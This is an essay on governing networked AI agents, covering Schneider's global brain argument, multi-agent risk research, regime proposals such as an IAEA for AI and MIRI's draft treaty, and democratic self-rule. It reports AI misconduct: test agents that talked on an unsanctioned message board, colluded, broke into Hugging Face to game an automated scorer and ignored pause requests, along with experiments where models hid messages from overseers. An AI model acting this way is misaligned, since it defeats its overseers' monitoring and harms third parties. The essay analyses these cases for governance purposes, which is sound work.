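# Global governance and ending the divide between governors and governed as responses to networked AI systems

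## What networked AI systems are and what could go wrong with them

Networked AI systems are AI systems, often with different owners, that exchange information or act on one another, so the outcome depends on how they interact. Some writers argue that no single company or state can govern such a network. They propose a working set of rules that applies across borders, and political arrangements in which the people who live under decisions about AI also make them. Both proposals rest on the claim that AI systems that behave well individually can behave badly together.

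Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or other software. A plain chatbot only answers, though nobody has drawn a sharp line between the two. When researchers speak of an agent's "goal" or "motive", they are describing its behaviour and logged reasoning, without implying anything about whether it has an inner life.

Suppose a shopper tells an AI shopping agent to buy a washing machine for less than 500 euros. One company owns the shopping agent, a second rents a pricing agent to the shop, and a bank runs the payment agent that screens for fraud. The shopping agent checks the price every few seconds. The pricing agent treats the checks as rising demand and raises the price. The shopping agent then tries small orders at several shops at once, and the payment agent blocks the card because the pattern resembles theft.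 The purchase fails, although each of the three owners can show that its product passed its tests.

That example is invented, but a cruder version happened in 2011, when two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case in a footnote as a harmless curiosity. The rest of the report, written by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers interactions that could do real damage.

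### The Global Brain Argument

*From LLMs to the Global Brain*, by the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), gives an account of where such networks lead. It draws on the older idea of a "global brain", in which people, computers and networks together form one planetary system that processes information. Schneider turns this idea into an argument with four premises.

The first premise is that AI will keep improving until one or more "hyperintelligent" systems exist. She uses the term for superintelligence, meaning machines that outdo people at everything, and also for "savant systems", which far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, qualify as savant systems. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make things up, flatter their users and reproduce the biases in their training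 data. By her definition, then, the first premise is already true and does not depend on further progress.

The second premise is that at least one of these systems is a global brain system. Such a system has an integrated presence on the internet at global scale, includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and behaves as a complex adaptive system. An economy is a complex adaptive system because its many parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings, no centre controls everything, and the whole does things that one would not expect from the rules its parts follow. Philosophers call this last property weak emergence. A full enough account of the parts would still, in principle, explain the whole. Schneider's running example is Alphabet, whose search, mail, maps and translation services already work together, and which has a profit motive to link them more tightly.

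The third premise is that people become "dynamical nodes" in the system, meaning that they send it information and it sends back information that affects what they do next. Brain implants would have this effect, but Schneider's argument does not need them. She also takes this premise to be true, because a social media feed that learns from each tap and picks the next item accordingly is enough. The fourth premise is that, if the first three hold, the people connected in this way are part of a global brain. Schneider therefore concludes that they are.

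The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, about which Schneider is tentative. She thinks it likely to come true within five to ten years if present trends continue (she finished the paper in January 2025), but she admits that she has not fully defended it and cannot tell whether it is already true. One reason is that governments may secretly run what she calls shadow megasystems, which draw on the data of public AI services and which outsiders cannot measure. She also describes a "network identification problem", in which several networks can use the same app for different purposes, so even specialists may be unable to tell where one network ends and another begins. If nobody can find the boundaries of a global brain or inspect its hidden parts, it is unclear what observation would count against the second premise, and this makes the premise a weak basis for a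 treaty.

The conclusion is also milder than the term "global brain" suggests. Schneider's definition covers both a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, and an autonomous one that forms and pursues its own goals. A company that fully controls its services could therefore own a global brain, and someone could accept the entire argument while worrying only about who controls the system.

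Earlier writers on the subject were mostly hopeful. In 1938 H. G. Wells imagined a constantly updated world encyclopedia that would make society more peaceful and united. In the 1990s Francis Heylighen and Ben Goertzel looked forward to an internet that joined its users into a collective intelligence, and Goertzel called the existing network the "larval form" of something far more exciting. Schneider does not expect the whole internet to become one intelligence, and she does not claim that a global brain would be conscious or have feelings. She thinks the optimists failed to foresee cyberattacks, social media bubbles and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour departs from what people intend. She grants that a planetary network of sensors could protect people from natural disasters and pandemics, but it could also let a surveillance state track everyone's movements.

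### The megasystem control problem

The part of Schneider's paper most relevant to governance does not depend on the four premises. AI safety researchers have long worried about a control problem in which one system becomes so much more capable than people that its makers can no longer direct it. In 2023, Schneider and Kyle Kilian described a different problem, which concerns AI megasystems, larger systems formed by interacting AI services. A company that owns all the services in a megasystem can at least set common aims for them. A hybrid megasystem forms from the services of different companies, which compete as well as cooperate. These services are trained for different purposes, users try to subvert some of them, and together they may behave in ways nobody designed. The megasystem control problem is how to control this combined behaviour.

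Companies test chatbots by releasing them cautiously, watching what they do and adjusting them. Microsoft did this in 2023 after an early version of its Bing chatbot told a reporter that it wanted to spread misinformation. Schneider compares using this approach on a megasystem to studying a single bird to explain a flock. Because internet services have many owners, she writes, "no single corporation or government has the capacity or authority" to control what a hybrid megasystem does.

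Her evidence is too weak to support her thesis. The main experiment she cites is a simulated game of hide-and-seek, run by OpenAI, in which two teams of AI players stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. She treats this as a sign of power-seeking, but hoarding the objects helped a team to win, and a single laboratory built the game and both teams. The experiment shows that AI systems can learn strategies their designers didn't expect. It doesn't show that the services of rival companies will coalesce into a system with aims of its own.

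### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues also object that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, but they break the danger into smaller parts that researchers can test. They classify failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. The researchers demonstrated this with simulated cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian conventions, which in their set-up meant moving to the left. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately gave the models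 conflicting rules. Still, testing either model alone would not have revealed a fault.

In the report, conflict means any case where agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome off the "Pareto frontier", meaning that another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none of them worse off. Overfishing is the standard example. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen language models in a 2024 benchmark where groups of models had to share a lake of fish, a common pasture and the burden of industrial pollution. Even the most advanced kept the shared resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Newer models may well do better. But making the models more obedient would not have helped, because an agent that faithfully serves a fishing company will keep fishing for that company. More generally, Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its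 principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, or where they want one system to act as a check on another. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and economists later found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. This could happen without anyone planning a cartel, because each program can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. The evidence is indirect, since the economists inferred coordination from the margins and had no record of an agreement. Language models can also hide their cooperation. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 passed messages to another model that an equally capable overseer failed to detect 26% of the time,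 compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent has private information and can deceive the others or misjudge them;
- network effects, where a small change in one agent or one connection transforms the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training and competition favour agents with undesirable dispositions;
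- destabilising dynamics, where agents that keep adapting to one another set off feedback loops, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of American share prices in 2010;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make promises that others believe, or make threats that they cannot take back;
- emergent agency, where harmless systems combine into something with goals or capabilities that none of them has alone;
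- multi-agent security, where groups of agents create new ways to attack and new weak points to defend.

Emergent agency comes closest to Schneider's megasystem. Most of the report's cases don't require such a system, which makes the argument for concern easier to accept.

Different failures need different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as something engineers can reduce with shared communication standards and better error handling. Conflict and collusion arise because agents gain from harmful acts, and the paper predicts that, under certain conditions, agents will drift towards such acts regardless of their safety training. The prediction is probably too pessimistic about training, since Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which an aversion to unequal outcomes made agents more cooperative. But it helps to show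 where politics is needed. A technical standards body could deal with much miscoordination, while conflict and collusion require someone with the power to change the incentives.

Specialists disagree on whether these risks are a separate class. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", and another wrote that proper controls on deployed systems can deal with agents that coordinate cyberattacks. A third suspected that interactions among millions of agents could be a key way in which people lose track of what AI is doing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. The disagreement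 matters more for law than for testing. If interaction mainly amplifies familiar harms, existing rules against fraud, price-fixing and hacking may cover many of them, provided that someone can establish who was responsible.

### The Hugging Face incident

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and fairly simple pricing software, but in July 2026 a large group of capable agents cooperated without permission and attacked a real company. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. Hugging Face did not then know which model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

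Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

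METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, and less at stealing answer keys. Some of the test's tasks were impossible because of an oversight, and the agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Much of their joint effort went into fooling the scorer. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking up solutions, but it also describes a preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer improperly and expected the scorer to reject it for that reason. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

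This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, and it was fairly well organised. Agents divided up the work, and one acted as a coordinator that, by METR's estimate, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents risked ruining their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Others noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking (earning a score in a way the designers did not intend), persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. However, agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

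METR's account has limits. The investigators had far more transcripts than they could read, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information before publication, although METR says it marked every redaction that affected something important to its conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

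The incident's biggest limit as evidence about governance is that one company, OpenAI, ran all the agents. A single internal model drove most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. So this was not a hybrid megasystem, and it does not show that agents from rival companies would find one another, or cooperate if they did. Copies of one model may work together more readily than different models do. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training its models to work in teams. The company was also able to shut the runs down, and began to do so on 19 July after a security alert. A sceptic can fairly say that the incident was a failure of one company's security and that better security would have prevented it.

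Two details weaken that reply. First, OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening in its own systems. One internal team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. If one owner with all its own logs needed weeks to see the pattern, several owners who each held a fraction of the logs would presumably need longer. Second, the harm crossed company lines. For days Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and proposed tools for tracing and stopping agents would have to provide that information.

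### The two proposed remedies

Global governance means making, monitoring and enforcing rules across borders without a world government. A regime is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that states and others accept for one issue. One such regime protects the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out the gases that damage it, without a higher authority ordering them to.

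The divide between governors and governed separates those who make binding decisions from those who must live under them. Borders between states are a related but separate matter, since a world without borders could still have this divide. A country can also give all its citizens a real share in government and still make decisions that bind foreigners who have no vote there.

The first remedy is a working global regime that holds networked AI systems to good ends, whichever company or country built the parts. It responds to Schneider's point that no single corporation or government has the capacity or authority to control a hybrid megasystem. The second remedy is to end the divide between governors and governed, so that the people subject to decisions about these systems also make them. This is appealing because if, as her third premise holds, people are nodes in systems that shape what they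 read, buy and believe, then whoever sets the rules of those systems governs those people, usually without asking them. Cadell Last, another theorist of the global brain, has proposed a global commons, a resource that its users manage together under their own rules instead of leaving it to a state or private owner.

Either remedy could exist without the other. A few governments and companies could run an effective global regime without giving anyone else a say, and a thoroughly democratic country could be unable to control the parts of the network that matter most to it.

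## The case for a global regime

Advocates of global rules for AI usually begin with the fact that AI can cause harm across borders. A company can train a model in one country, run it on rented computers in a second and sell access to it in a third, and an agent built on that model can damage a business in a fourth. Lawmakers in the fourth country have no say over how the company trained the model or tested the agent. A mostly Chinese group of experts argues in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that national rules struggle to constrain AI and that no country can escape its effects.

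For now, the way AI services work is better evidence that harm crosses borders than any count of cases, including the counts cited in support of a global regime. The European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024, but only 322 of them, about 3%, hit more than one member state. That share probably understates cross-border harm, since an attack on a single country can come from abroad. The count also covers cyberattacks in general, with or without AI. Documented AI incidents reportedly rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but some of that rise must come from wider use of AI and from more people looking for incidents.

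Where harm can spread everywhere, the least careful jurisdiction largely sets the level of risk for everyone. Suppose ten countries each host developers who could release a system that does damage worldwide. In nine of them, the chance of such a release in a given year is 1%. In the tenth, which hardly checks its companies, it is 20%. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one release is 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.80), or about 27%. Cutting the risk in all nine careful countries to zero would lower the total only to 20%, while cutting the tenth country's risk to 1% would lower it to below 10%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why careful countries may gain more from changing a careless neighbour's conduct than from improving their own.

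A government that requires strict testing bears the burden at home but shares the added safety with the whole world, so each government has a reason to set weaker rules than it would like every government to have. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) warns that companies can also move to places with weak rules.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that better defences would be enough to protect a state. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cost far less than the defences against them. Even where defenders can win in the end, attackers may have the advantage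 for a few dangerous years first. Stopping its own developers would not gain a state much time either. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would probably break down within a couple of years.

In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess groups advanced AI with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as problems that only planet-wide measures can solve. He thinks past efforts, including the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, fell far short mainly because every nation continues to fend for itself.

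Careful actors therefore need common rules that also bind careless ones. This argument is strong for harms that spread across borders but weak for local harms. If a city uses biased software to sort job applications, its own legislature can deal with it. The argument also doesn't settle how much power the common rules require or who should hold it. A technical standard, a treaty and a world agency could each provide common rules, and people who accept the argument disagree sharply about which to build.

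### An atomic energy agency for AI

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for work on superintelligence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. It remains the best-known proposal for a single authority with binding powers.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspection. These states declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then visit, compare the operators' records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The agency cannot punish a state itself, but if the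 figures don't match or the state refuses access, its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

North Korea's case went through all these steps. In 1992 it declared a small amount of plutonium. Inspectors' samples suggested it had made more, and after it refused to open two suspect sites, the board referred it to the Security Council in 1993. The inspectors had caught a false declaration, but North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Klein and Patrick count this among the agency's notable failures, though they call its overall record of exposing violations and limiting the spread of weapons impressive.

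States accept these intrusions partly because they get peaceful nuclear technology in return. The treaty recognises a right to this technology and commits the nuclear powers to share it with states that accept safeguards. Both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep weapons from spreading, so a country that disliked the conditions had no other supplier.

An AI equivalent would need something that states can declare and inspectors can count. Specialised chips are the most likely candidate, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and only a few countries make them. A state would presumably declare its large data centres and training runs, and inspectors would check the declaration against the chips they found and the electricity each site used. The authority that the OpenAI founders wanted would also audit projects above a threshold, hold them to safety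 standards and restrict the release of dangerous systems.

The nuclear analogy holds for chips but is weaker for the rest of AI. Klein and Patrick point out that most of what makes up AI spreads easily and has countless ordinary uses, unlike a weapons programme. A trained model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so an inspector cannot detect theft by checking whether anything is missing. The IAEA deals with states, but private companies lead the development of AI and have little commercial reason to slow down. Klein and Patrick also think that fear of mutual destruction pushed Washington and Moscow towards restraint, and in 2024 they saw no comparable fear between Washington and Beijing.

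A more important difference for networked systems is that nobody can set a threshold for an AI model comparable to the IAEA's for plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, whoever holds it and whatever else is nearby. Miscoordination, conflict and collusion, however, can arise among AI systems that would each pass an inspection. An agency modelled on the IAEA could probably find large computing projects, but it would be much worse at noticing how finished systems affect one another.

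### MIRI's draft agreement

A detailed draft by Scher and colleagues from November 2025 proposes a binding regime that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which they think may take decades. They think current methods are likely to produce systems that do not share human aims, and that a superintelligence of that kind could cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher, assuming that someone builds AI that can outdo people at every task.

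The central rule limits the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The draft has three bands:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring;
- below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The proposed limit on training compute is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the rule would have prohibited both. People could keep using existing models, and the rule has exceptions for AI with a specific purpose, such as driving a car. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to revisit the figures.

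To make secret training difficult, the agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible with low-precision arithmetic, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the outright ban begins, but only about a week to reach 10²², where training begins to require approval. The chip limit would therefore help enforce the ban far more than it would help enforce the approval requirement.

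Governments would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check what the owners do with them. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject tracking only new chips, since the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock.

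The draft also restricts research, which the drafters call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They include this restriction because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on computation. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the ban about 15 months after it took effect. The 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips within two years to give the same protection, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and that interviews and whistleblower schemes could show whether they were obeying the rules.

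An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and others possible later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The drafters want as many countries as possible to join the agreement but only a few to be able to change it, so that it can adapt quickly. They are open about giving those few the power, which means two governments could rewrite rules that bind nearly everyone.

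Enforcement would begin with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment for countries that stay outside the regime. If a government or company still worked towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), members would apply diplomatic pressure, visa bans and sanctions. After that they could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". This wording could permit sabotage and perhaps armed force. The provision is alarming, but a regime meant to restrain the least careful country cannot depend on that country's consent.

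Scher and colleagues leave the terms for ending the halt to negotiation. They suggest that governments might wait for alignment researchers to build a record of success over years, for experts to agree that methods of aligning superintelligence work, for strong controls on misuse, and for a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Inspectors could not measure most of these things, so deciding when to end the halt would be a political judgement, presumably the Council's. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would leave the judgement to an international agency, which could raise the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. That agency would also do the research, so it would be judging the safety of its own work.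 Scher and colleagues also foresee a messier ending, in which leaders who fear a secret project abroad abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence themselves.

They answer the suggestion to wait and pause later by arguing that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They reply to those who expect AI to solve the alignment problem for us that a system capable enough to do so may already be unsafe. They answer the objection about tyranny by arguing that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more than their agreement would. These replies carry weight for a reader who already thinks the risk of extinction is around one in ten. A government that puts it at one in ten thousand would see too little benefit to justify banning research, searching for every large cluster of chips and losing many useful products.

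The draft leaves a large gap for networked AI systems because it restricts making new models but lets people run existing ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were carrying out a test that OpenAI had set them. An agreement would probably have prevented the attack if it had been in force before OpenAI trained the models behind those agents, since the models would not have existed, but one that took effect afterwards would leave them in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a trained system can cause catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that this would require more invasive measures.

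They also concede that no political will exists for the whole agreement, and they offer a staged version that begins with transparency and trust-building measures. In *Planet in Peril*, Bess proposes a much slower path, in which the United Nations changes gradually over the coming century and what he calls a mature system of global governance follows in the twenty-second. That pace suits nuclear weapons, which states have lived with uneasily for eighty years. If superintelligence arrives within a decade, as Scher and colleagues fear it could, most of Bess's reforms would come too late to affect it. If it is much further off, his path has the advantage of letting states see each step work before they take the next.

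### Many linked institutions

Klein and Patrick think that AI raises too many problems, for too many parties, for any one body to handle. They instead expect a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the rest. Climate change already has one, which includes a UN framework treaty, a body that assesses the science (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), several funds and development banks, the International Energy Agency and a coalition of cities.

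Such an arrangement lets different groups make progress on science, trade and military uses at the same time. It also lets each group choose its members. Rivals may have to meet to discuss weapons, companies may need a formal seat when a body writes technical standards, and a few like-minded countries may move faster alone. It can begin without a treaty. Klein and Patrick think treaties on many AI issues are impossible in the short and medium term, so they would start with voluntary principles and let some become law.

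They give the complex four jobs, and for each they consider a familiar model. For telling governments what AI can do, they consider a body like the IPCC, but its full assessments appear only every six or seven years, and a report on AI would be useless by then. They suggest smaller panels and a service that warns of dangers as they emerge. For setting standards, they look to the International Civil Aviation Organization. It audits how states apply its safety rules, and its members are supposed to close their airspace to an airline that breaks them. But AI has uses in every industry, so they would rather teach existing agencies about AI than create a single agency for it.

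The complex should also spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The nuclear bargain, which offers access in exchange for restraint, is an attractive model, but a country that dislikes Western conditions might turn to China. The remaining job is collective security, and here Klein and Patrick put more hope in modest steps than in treaties. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, removed no weapons but made a fatal misunderstanding less likely.

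The example most relevant to the careless tenth country is the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It rates how well countries apply its standards, and banks tend to reduce their dealings with countries on its blacklist. The International Monetary Fund and the Security Council later accepted its standards. Klein and Patrick suggest that a club of countries could rate AI jurisdictions in the same way and discourage companies from investing in lax ones. This might work on a small country that wants foreign data centres, but it would work less well on one with its own chips, capital and customers. A rival bloc could also issue its own ratings.

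In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), scholars at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, argue that a patchwork of institutions is the best available form of governance for a technology that changes this quickly. They compare it to the internet, a "network of networks" in which data can route around a break. Similarly, if one forum stalls, governments can work through another. Some bodies will duplicate each other's efforts, which the scholars welcome as a natural experiment in what works.

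The main example is a series of steps that began in the G7 and that no central body planned. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study networked AI, and the G7 handed the work to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By 2019 this work had led to a set of principles, which influenced the larger G20. After the release of ChatGPT, the White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers, and the G7 turned these into a code of conduct in 2023. Another 49 governments joined a group to support the code, and in 2024 the OECD finished a system through which companies report on how they apply it.

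It is a real achievement, but almost all of it consists of principles, voluntary promises and reports. The comparison with the internet helps explain why. Engineers could agree on internet standards without a central authority because everyone gained by following them, and a computer that used its own system of addresses would cut itself off. Miscoordination between AI agents is a similar problem, and a loose network could do a great deal to reduce it. A company that skips a costly safety test, however, gains by breaking the rule for as long as others keep it. Kerry and colleagues themselves note that the internet's design helped harmful information spread and that engineers had to add much of its security afterwards.

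### Testing the two designs

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared central and scattered institutions by looking at how earlier ones had fared, mostly in trade and the environment. It predates these proposals, so its comparison is a useful test.

Central bodies take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to a 38% cut. AI will keep advancing during such negotiations. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit negotiators set at the start of three years of talks would be 27 times too high by the end. MIRI's Council of two partly avoids this problem, because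 two governments that both want a deal can reach one quickly. Informal groups are faster still. The G7 had its code of conduct ready within a year of ChatGPT's release, although it is easier to agree quickly when members don't have to change much.

The historical record suggests that central bodies have more authority. Drafters of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided measures that restrict trade because they feared conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment that corrected this. But Cihon and colleagues also observe that the WTO had the support of the United States and may simply have institutionalised American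 power. A new institution will not make reluctant great powers willing to be bound.

Most designs also have to trade strict rules against wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change kept legal obligations few so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI body to face the same choice between restricting its membership to keep its powers and giving up powers to win members. This is a problem for the argument for a global regime, which calls for both strict rules and wide membership. Neither strict rules that exclude a careless country nor weak rules that it signs would reduce the risk it poses. The MIRI draft is meant to avoid the trade-off by forcing outsiders to comply. Klein and Patrick, who propose linked institutions, mostly accept the trade-off and hope that a strict club will attract more members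 later.

Any of these institutions could fall under the influence of the interests it is supposed to govern. A central body gives companies a single place to lobby, and Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Having many bodies favours whoever can afford to send people to all of them. Leading AI firms took part in the OECD's expert group but seemed to give the UN's meetings a lower priority. Campaigning groups with small budgets may drop out altogether. Industry money also reaches the debate about how to design these institutions. Microsoft and Meta give to both Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, and Google gives to the Centre. Kerry and colleagues disclose this and state that donations did not influence their findings. The donations do not refute their argument, but a system of overlapping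 voluntary bodies would suit those donors better than MIRI's ban.

Where there are many forums, governments can pick the one that suits them. Rich countries resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference, where poorer countries had more influence. They moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. But when talks on landmines stalled in the established forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments took the issue elsewhere and produced the Ottawa Treaty. The United States has led most of the successful moves, so an open choice of forum will usually help powerful states, though it sometimes lets weaker parties get around a veto.

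Cihon and colleagues do not say whether centralised or fragmented governance is better. They think a well-designed central body with a manageable remit could do much good, but a badly designed one would be worse than fragmentation because it could block better efforts for years. In 2020 they advised watching whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated or filled the gaps between them. There has been some coordination since. In 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with that of the Global Partnership on AI, a separate body with overlapping members. The gaps are harder to fill. Kerry and colleagues describe some binding rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, but most of the international initiatives they list rely on voluntary principles, codes and reports, which give nobody the power to demand logs from several owners after an attack.

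The World Internet Conference's framework starts from that fragmentation and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme that produced it. The Conference is based in Beijing, and the writing group came from its own staff and from institutes in the city. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Lenovo, many Chinese academics and officials, and fewer scholars from Britain, Germany, Brazil, Russia and elsewhere.

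The framework fits Chinese policy. According to Kerry and colleagues, China wants international work on AI to go through the UN, where member states decide, while the United States prefers arrangements that include companies and other private groups. The framework also condemns export controls and "technological blockades", with footnotes that point to American policy. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would use export controls as its first tool against countries outside its coalition. The fit with Chinese policy does not make the framework's proposal wrong. A system centred on the UN would give a vote to some 185 governments that belong to neither the G7 nor MIRI's proposed Council of two, but not to the people those governments rule, many of whom have no real vote at home.

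## The case for ending the divide between governors and governed

The case for ending the divide between governors and governed starts from an old idea about freedom, that people are free when they make the rules they obey. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave it its best-known form in *The Social Contract* (1762). He asked how people could gain the protection of a community while each still obeyed only himself. He answered that all citizens should make the laws together, because someone who obeys a law he helped to make is following his own will, even when the law gets in his way.

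Rousseau wrote that the English were free only while electing members of Parliament and were slaves afterward. He wanted citizens to make the laws themselves and a smaller body of officials to carry them out. He thought only a people of gods could also do its own daily governing, and that self-rule worked best in a small state whose citizens could meet. Some later admirers of self-rule have dropped his limits on both what citizens do themselves and the size of the state.

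Hans Kelsen, a legal theorist who helped to draft Austria's constitution of 1920, argued in *The Essence and Value of Democracy* (1920, expanded in 1929) that people resent taking orders from others who are no better than they are, but cannot live together without binding rules. Democracy is meant to solve this by making the rulers and the ruled the same people. Kelsen admitted that it never quite succeeds, because anyone who loses a vote lives under a rule he rejects. He defended simple majorities because they keep the number of such people as small as possible. Suppose 100 villagers share a rule about a well. If changing the rule takes a unanimous vote, one villager can hold 99 others to a rule they dislike. If it takes 67 votes, 34 villagers can hold the other 66 to it. If it takes 51, blocking a change requires at least 50 villagers, so they can hold at most 50 others to the rule.

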